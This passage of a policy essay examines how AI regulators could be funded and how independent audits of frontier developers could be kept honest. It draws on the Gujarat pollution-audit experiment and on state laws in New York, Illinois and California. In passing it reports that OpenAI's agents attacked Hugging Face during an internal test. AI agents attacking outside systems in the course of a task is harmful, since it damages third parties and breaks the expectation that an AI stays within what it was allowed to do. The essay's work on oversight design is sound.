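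A court can make a director request money, but it can't easily make him use it well. *CFPB receives funding for continued operations* (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026) noted when the $145 million arrived that nobody outside the bureau knew how it would spend the money. The 2010 law had moved the funding decision from hundreds of legislators to one official, which worked well only while that official wanted the bureau to exist. If a formula had set an automatic transfer, Vought could not have withheld funding by declining to request it, though he could still have told the examiners to stay at home.

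### New York's levy on frontier developers

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* will soon introduce the first American AI levy. It requires the Department of Financial Services to charge developers with revenue above $500 million for the full cost of administering the act, including overheads. These developers may not develop or operate a frontier model in the state without paying their share, and the department can penalise late payment after a hearing.

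The act's levy doesn't have to cover all the start-up costs. The state budget provides $10.4 million for computer systems and staff, according to Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*, a Ukrainian news report. In September 2026 the governor announced the office's first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who had worked for an AI security company (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Staff from elsewhere in the department were already working on the law, and the state said more full-time employees would follow. The office can also call on a new evaluation centre at Binghamton University, which has $55 million in donations and capital, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

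The clause that creates the levy requires developers to pay "pro rata" but doesn't specify in proportion to what. The choice could matter a great deal to the smallest developers. If five developers split a cost of $10.4 million equally, each would pay $2.08 million, which is 0.4% of revenue for a company that has just passed the threshold and about 0.003% for one with $70 billion. If they split it by revenue, the company at the threshold would pay less than $40,000. The EU's experience in court suggests that New York should set the method in a proper regulation before it sends bills.

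New York's levy will also last only as long as the RAISE Act does. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and a White House official told Spangler that restrictive states shouldn't dictate national policy. If a federal law such as the FRONTIER Act overrode the RAISE Act, New York would have little left to charge for.

### What a $100 million levy would cost

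A national regulator would need more money than New York's office. The $100 million a year that Obernolte suggested for CAISI can serve as an example. Axios reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's revenue was running at nearly $70 billion a year, and Reuters reported in August that Anthropic's was running at over $65 billion. Both reports rely on unnamed sources. The figures also extrapolate recent revenue to a full year, so they can be well above what a fast-growing company earned over the past twelve months.

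If the two companies paid the whole $100 million in proportion to these figures, the rate would be

$100 million ÷ ($70 billion + $65 billion) = 0.074%

or about 7 cents for every $100 of revenue. OpenAI would pay about $52 million and Anthropic about $48 million. If their true revenue were only half as high, the rate would still be just 0.15%. Affordability is therefore a weak objection to a levy on the largest developers.

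The measure used to divide a levy could matter much more to a smaller developer than to a larger one. In a hypothetical example, three developers share a $100 million levy. The first has revenue of $70 billion, the second $65 billion, and the third, a well-funded start-up, $1 billion. They use 50%, 30% and 20% of their combined computing power, and have six, four and ten models on the market. The start-up would pay about $0.7 million if the levy were divided in proportion to revenue, $20 million if it were divided by computing power, and $50 million if it were divided by number of models.

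| How they share the levy | First developer | Second developer | Start-up |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| By revenue | $51.5 million | $47.8 million | $0.7 million |
| By computing power | $50 million | $30 million | $20 million |
| By number of models | $30 million | $20 million | $50 million |

Computing power is probably a better guide to a model's danger than revenue, because a start-up can train a very capable model before it has many customers. But a levy based on computing power would cost this start-up 2% of its revenue, and the regulator would have to check figures that developers treat as secret. The number of models matches the testing work more closely, since each new model may need its own tests, but it is also the easiest measure to manipulate. The start-up could relabel its ten models as versions of one and cut its bill from $50 million to about $9 million without changing anything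 the regulator has to test.

Revenue is simpler to check, but a levy based on it has to specify whose revenue counts. Alphabet takes in about $400 billion a year, most of it from advertising. If the levy covered the whole corporate group, Alphabet would pay about $75 million of a $100 million bill shared with OpenAI and Anthropic. If it covered only revenue from AI, Alphabet could argue for years about how much of its search advertising depends on AI.

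A user fee for each test would be simpler still, but it would suit only a regulator that can require testing, because a developer is less likely to volunteer a model to CAISI or AISI if it must pay $200,000 for the test.

### When two companies pay the whole budget

A levy on a handful of AI developers would be unusual because no listed company pays more than a small part of the PCAOB's budget, while OpenAI would pay more than half of the regulator's budget in the two-company example. If OpenAI withheld a payment during a dispute, the regulator might not be able to pay its staff. If one company bought the other or left the regulator's jurisdiction, the remaining company would face a bill twice as large and have a good argument for reducing it.

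A fixed rate would create a worse problem. Suppose the regulator ordered OpenAI to withdraw its most popular model and the company's revenue fell by $20 billion. At 0.074%, the regulator would lose nearly $15 million a year because of its own order. With a fixed total, the companies would cover the lost share in the next year's bill, and the regulator's income would stay the same. A government could also advance the money from the treasury and collect it from the developers afterwards. The regulator would then get its budget on time even if a company refused to pay, but the advance would need legal protection against cuts in the yearly budget.

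### Other proposals and the objections to them

California considered making developers pay before New York did. An early version of SB 1047, its 2024 bill on frontier AI, would have created a division funded by fees on developers. Anthropic suggested removing the division, and legislators did so before passing the bill, which the governor then vetoed. At the federal level, the FRONTIER Act charges developers only a registration fee.

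Small developers worry more about the rules that come with a levy than about the levy itself. Many start-ups opposed SB 1047 because they expected its duties to favour companies with large legal departments. BurgherGray's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), a law firm's critique of the version signed in December 2025, warned of unintended consequences for emerging companies as well as large ones. The final act's $500 million revenue threshold resolves the complaint about cost, since a young company pays nothing. But it also gives a company with $490 million in revenue some reason to delay sales until the next year to stay below the threshold. A levy that started at zero and rose gradually above the threshold would avoid this.

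People who fear capture have a stronger case here, because a regulator with two main payers would know exactly whose money it was spending. The developers could also use the yearly argument over the total levy to complain about a particular investigation. The PCAOB's design suggests a partial remedy, which is to charge someone other than the companies being inspected. An AI regulator could collect part of its money from large businesses that use AI. They benefit from knowing that a model is safe, and no single one would have much influence over the regulator.

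A regulator funded by appropriations can also be captured, because developers can lobby the legislators who set its budget. This lobbying is harder to see than a published levy, and it can reduce the budget to zero. The risk of capture is therefore a better reason to keep developers out of decisions about the size of the budget than to make taxpayers fund it.

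## When the audited company pays the auditor

A levy still needs a public body to collect and spend it. A legislature can avoid most of that work by making companies buy their own audits, as listed companies already do for their accounts. The government then pays only for people to read the reports and act on them. But a company that buys an audit usually wants a good result, and the best experiment on such audits found that many auditors reported one regardless of the facts.

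### How the auditor comes to depend on the client

The conflict of interest starts when the company chooses an auditor. The company can look for a firm known to be lenient, so a firm that wants business has a reason to become known for leniency. An auditor can also offer a lower price by skipping expensive tests. During the audit, the company's staff control how quickly the auditor gets files and answers. The auditor usually shows managers a draft, and they argue over the wording. A year later the contract comes up for renewal, and a company that disliked the report can hire someone else.

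Being paid by the audited company can affect an auditor's findings even if nobody takes a bribe. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites an argument from psychological research that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. It also cites a comparison of two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies. One agency was paid by those companies and the other by investors, and their ratings differed more where the first seemed to have more business at stake.

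The deterrence condition applies to auditors too. Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $400,000 a year from each of ten clients and expects to keep them all for five more years. One client will leave if the auditor reports a breach, so the auditor would lose $2 million by reporting it. If the government discovers a false report, it bans the auditor, who loses all ten clients, worth $20 million in profit. With a 5% chance of discovery, the expected loss from lying is $1 million, so the auditor does better by lying. With a 20% chance, the expected loss is $4 million, and the auditor does better by telling the truth.

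A ban deters an auditor much less if it has few clients. If this auditor had only two, a ban would cost it $4 million, and the government would have to discover more than half of all false reports to make honest reporting more profitable. AI auditors will probably have few clients, because only a handful of companies train the most capable models.

### The experiment in Gujarat

The High Court of Gujarat introduced India's first private environmental audits in 1996. Each year, plants likely to pollute heavily had to hire an auditor, who visited in three seasons, measured pollution and reported to the plant and the state regulator. Each audit team needed four people with relevant degrees, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could ban a dishonest auditor or close a plant that filed no audit.

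A proper audit of a textile factory cost roughly 40,000 rupees, but the average plant that disclosed its payment had spent about 24,000. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or $200. Many auditors evidently weren't taking all the samples. The regulator thought the reports too inaccurate to use and hardly reviewed them. Industry asked the court to abolish the audits because the regulator did nothing with them, but the court refused.

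Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. At 233 of these, chosen at random, they made four changes:

1. The researchers assigned the auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
2. The auditor received a fixed 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central pool, whatever the report contained.
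3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other 240 plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the experiment, the engineers also repeated measurements at some of these plants, without the auditors expecting it. This let the researchers compare reported pollution with actual pollution under both systems.

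The auditors hired by the plants had been misreporting on a large scale. They reported that 93% of plants kept particles from boiler chimneys within the legal limit, but the repeat measurements showed 59% of plants above it. The auditors placed 73% of their readings between 75% and 100% of the permitted level, apparently because an invented figure in that range would pass without looking unusual. Only 19% of the repeat measurements fell in the same range.

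Across all pollutants, these auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new arrangement cut that by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Some misreporting continued, since 39% of particle readings by auditors under the new arrangement still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat measurements.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Firms that did so reported more pollution at plants assigned to them than at plants that had hired them, so better auditors don't explain the improvement.

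Plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, a survey found that their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* gives as a 28% reduction. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and air pollution did not clearly change. The size of the effect is uncertain because a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of it. Limiting their influence reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, although Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

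The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose, because the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions in pollution. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases where it was under one and a half times the limit. Accurate audits therefore changed behaviour mainly where a serious penalty was likely.

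Duflo and colleagues put the cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300, but they call these figures tentative. The estimate of what plants spent to reduce pollution covers only equipment, and the value of cleaner water and air depends on strong assumptions. The researchers also raised the money for the central pool themselves, so the experiment didn't test whether a government would keep paying for one.

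The experiment also could not show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began receiving bonuses for accuracy, which suggests that the bonuses helped. But each change probably depended on the others. An auditor who is paid a higher fee but whose measurements are never repeated can keep the money without doing better audits, and one who still needs the company to rehire them has a reason to be lenient even if someone occasionally checks the readings.

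### What Gujarat kept

Gujarat kept the random assignment. The regulator approved changes to its audit scheme in 2012 and issued a revised version in January 2015, according to 3ie, which helped pay for the study. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither plants nor officials can choose them, and plants pay a fixed fee. The Harvard Gazette's *Pilot project prompts pollution control reforms in Indian state* reports that the new guidelines also required someone to double-check auditors' work. J-PAL's description of the statewide scheme doesn't mention an accuracy bonus.

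Independent auditors did not guarantee useful reports. The Comptroller and Auditor General of India's *Other important issues*, a chapter of a 2022 report on air pollution in the state, examined 26 environmental audits from 2017-18 and 2018-19. Only six calculated the total quantity of pollution a plant emitted, and five of those calculations were wrong. Some emissions figures didn't match the regulator's own inspections or the plants' continuous monitors. The auditors had measured noise only during the day, although the limit is different at night. The regulator hadn't challenged the missing emissions data or night readings, and the public couldn't see the reports.

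The state replied that its rules limit the concentration of pollution rather than the total quantity, which fairly answers one of these criticisms. The plants included refineries and power stations, while the experiment covered smaller factories, so the findings don't show that the reform failed at those factories. But they show that an auditor the company didn't choose can still file a poor report if the regulator doesn't read it carefully.

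Gujarat kept the part of the reform that companies paid for but cut the staff it paid for itself, which left the regulator with fewer people to read the reports. In February 2018 the state abolished 223 of the regulator's 728 posts, and by March 2021, 105 of its 513 posts were vacant. Between 2007-08 and 2019-20, the number of permits under the main pollution laws more than tripled, but the number of samples the regulator analysed rose by only a quarter.

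India has since adopted random assignment nationally, through the Environment Audit Rules that its Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued in August 2025. The rules leave audit fees to later guidelines, so it isn't yet clear whether auditors will be paid from a central pool. They also refer to audits that a company itself assigns, which is hard to reconcile with random assignment. The regulators may again be the weak point. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* reports that nearly one in five posts at the central pollution regulator was vacant in May 2025.

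### Mandatory audits in Illinois

Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of frontier developers when it enacted SB 315 in 2026. Tech Jacks Solutions reports that the Illinois House passed the bill 110 to 0. That support fits the budget-setter's inequality, because legislators could take credit for the audits while someone else paid for them.

The requirement applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It begins on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the developer must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance and assess its internal controls. The auditor must have technical expertise in AI safety. According to Wilson Sonsini, the developer must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including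 unredacted versions of documents it publishes in redacted form.

This is much better access than METR and Redwood had at OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face. According to a summary of the law by Carahsoft, a technology supplier, the auditor must have no financial interest in the developer. A summary and a redacted version of the report must be published within 30 days and sent to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general.

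But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. Since it hires the auditor annually, it can apparently replace one whose report it disliked. The ban on financial interests covers owning the developer's shares, but an auditor may still want next year's contract. Gujarat's original scheme also had rules on qualifications and penalties for dishonesty, but they didn't stop auditors from pleasing their clients.

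AI audits will also leave more room for judgement than pollution readings do. The audit mainly covers the part of the law about safety frameworks, the documents in which developers explain how they will handle catastrophic risks. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, the auditor determines whether the developer has "substantially complied". If a company promised 20 tests and ran 18, one auditor could call that substantial compliance and another could call it a failure. Neither would have to falsify anything, and the company could hire the more lenient one.

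The law requires auditors to follow generally accepted standards, but the Associated Press reported in November 2026 that there was still no standard process for testing how safely AI agents act in the real world. A developer also writes its own safety framework, and it might find a modest one easier to comply with than an ambitious one. The audits could still catch a company that promised a safeguard and never installed it, which outsiders often can't discover.

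### California's register of auditors

California instead regulated the auditors first. On September 9, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. CIO Dive reports that SB 813 sets out how outside organisations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law, and that AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence and integrity.

Before Newsom signed the bills, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) noted that neither California's frontier AI law nor New York's required developers to hire an independent auditor. A register can improve the audits that companies buy voluntarily or that another law requires, but it doesn't by itself make developers buy them.

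Under the 2025 draft of AB 1405, auditors would pay enrolment fees to cover the cost of administering the register, according to LegiPlex, and would send their reports to the company they audited. A March 2026 draft assigns enrolment and reports of misconduct to the state's Government Operations Agency, according to AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*. The final law may differ in these details.

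A complaints office is useful, but a lenient audit rarely produces a complaint, because the company is happy with the result, the auditor keeps the client, and nobody else may have seen the evidence. The researchers in Gujarat discovered the false readings by measuring again at the same pipes and chimneys.

### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. The government can't enforce it in court. By November, the administration hadn't said how it would monitor whether the companies were keeping their promises.

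Since 2002, American listed companies have had to let a committee of independent directors, rather than the managers, hire the financial auditor. An AI auditor hired the same way could be somewhat more independent, because it would have less reason to fear the executives whose decisions it examines. But the directors still have a duty to the company and its shareholders, and an auditor can harm both by reporting that a profitable model is unsafe.

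Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to accept embedded evaluators, outside specialists who work inside a company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the commitment in an essay on September 12, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match it. Embedded evaluators could see problems much earlier than an annual auditor. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, so an evaluator with access to the logs might have noticed before Hugging Face did, while an auditor arriving later could only have explained what had gone wrong.

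Working inside the company also makes evaluators more dependent on it, because they need its computers, security passes and the cooperation of colleagues they see every day. The Associated Press notes that the companies can limit outside evaluators' access and stop using them. An evaluator who could lose access has a reason to object only to the most serious problems, even if someone else pays their salary.

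| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor and can end the work | Who pays | Who sees the findings | Public check on the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat experiment | Researchers, by random assignment | Central pool | Regulator and plant | Repeat measurement of 20% of readings |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer | Developer | Two state offices; the public sees a redacted version | State offices receive the report |
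| California AB 1405 | Company seeking the audit | Company | Company, in the 2025 draft | State register |
| White House accord | Probably the company | Probably the company | Unclear | No monitoring plan by November 2026 |
| Embedded evaluators | Developer | Developer or donors | Depends on the agreement | None required by law |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | OpenAI | The evaluators' own funds | Public, after OpenAI's redactions | None |

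### Evaluators funded by donations

Donations can remove the auditor's need for the developer's money. METR took no payment from OpenAI for its work on the Hugging Face attack. In 2024 it announced about $17 million of support through the Audacious Project, which brings together wealthy donors to fund charities. An organisation with such support can publish an unwelcome finding without losing its main source of income.

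Donors paid for the investigators' independence, but a donation doesn't give METR the right to enter a developer's offices. METR could investigate only what OpenAI agreed to, and it relied on OpenAI for free computing that many charities couldn't have afforded.

Donors can also have a financial stake in AI developers. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and one of the best-known donors to AI safety research, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. This doesn't mean that he or any other donor would interfere with an evaluation. But a rule that stops auditors from owning shares in a developer does little about donors who own them unless it also covers the auditor's funding.

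Donations can also stop at any time, and a donor may prefer funding new research to funding checks on the same company for a tenth year. They are therefore better suited to developing methods and investigating unusual incidents than to carrying out a permanent legal duty.

### What an audit might cost

Nobody has yet carried out an annual audit under the Illinois law, so any estimate of what an audit would cost is rough. One starting point is the fundraising goal of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage founded to promote independent audits. Fortune reported in January 2026 that AVERI wanted to raise $13 million to cover 14 staff for two years. That is about $464,000 per person per year, including overheads.

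If auditing one developer took eight people a full year and $2 million of computing, it would cost about $5.7 million at AVERI's cost per person. That is just over 1% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, and less than 0.01% for one with $70 billion. METR's $17 million grant would pay for about three such audits. Reviewing only documents would cost much less, but it might not reveal that a safeguard exists only on paper.

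Finding the auditors could be harder than paying them. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a lobby group for technology companies, has argued that no credible independent audit industry exists yet, according to Tech Jacks Solutions. The association has an interest in delaying the requirement, but the shortage is real. Auditing five developers at this scale would take 40 specialists, and governments and developers are already competing to hire people with those skills.

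A legal requirement should attract more auditors by guaranteeing them customers. Many of the best candidates will be former employees of developers, and some will still own shares. Under Illinois's rule, they would presumably have to sell those shares before auditing their former employer. They might also hope to work there again, which is harder to prohibit without making the shortage worse.

Random assignment would need to last longer for AI than it did in Gujarat. An auditor may need months to understand a developer's systems, so changing auditors every year would waste much of the fee. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors have start-up costs like these. A state could assign an auditor for three years, let the developer object only to a specific conflict of interest, and collect a fixed fee in advance. With only three qualified audit firms, the state would have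 few to draw from, but the developer still couldn't reward a firm for leniency.

### What the government still has to pay for

If five developers each needed a $5.7 million audit, they would directly pay a total of about $29 million a year. The government would still need people to approve and assign auditors, read their reports and take a developer to court. Ten staff would cost $4.6 million at AVERI's cost per person.

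It would also need to repeat some of the auditors' tests. Repeating a fifth of the work, as in Gujarat, would add $5.7 million and bring the public cost to about $10 million a year, roughly CAISI's present appropriation. If it did all the audits itself, the total would be about $33 million. On these figures, private audits would save the public budget around two thirds of the cost, and the government could recover the rest through a levy.

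Retesting an AI model is harder than retesting a chimney ten days later, because the developer may have changed the model in the meantime. The developer would have to preserve the exact version the auditor tested, along with its settings and logs, and give the government access to them. Otherwise it could attribute any difference between the two results to a change in the model.

Logan Koepke of Upturn, a nonprofit that works on civil rights and technology, asked the Associated Press what role government testing has if companies hire outside evaluators. Checking those evaluators would be a good use of a small institute like CAISI. It couldn't test every version of every model on $10 million a year, but it could run enough tests without warning to make a false report risky for an auditor.

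CAISI couldn't do this under its current voluntary agreements, because a developer could refuse the second test. Congress or a state would have to make access compulsory and decide what happens to an auditor whose results prove badly wrong. If a legislature required the audits but didn't provide staff to check them, it would repeat Gujarat's original mistake, and developers could pay millions of dollars a year for reports that nobody has reason to believe.
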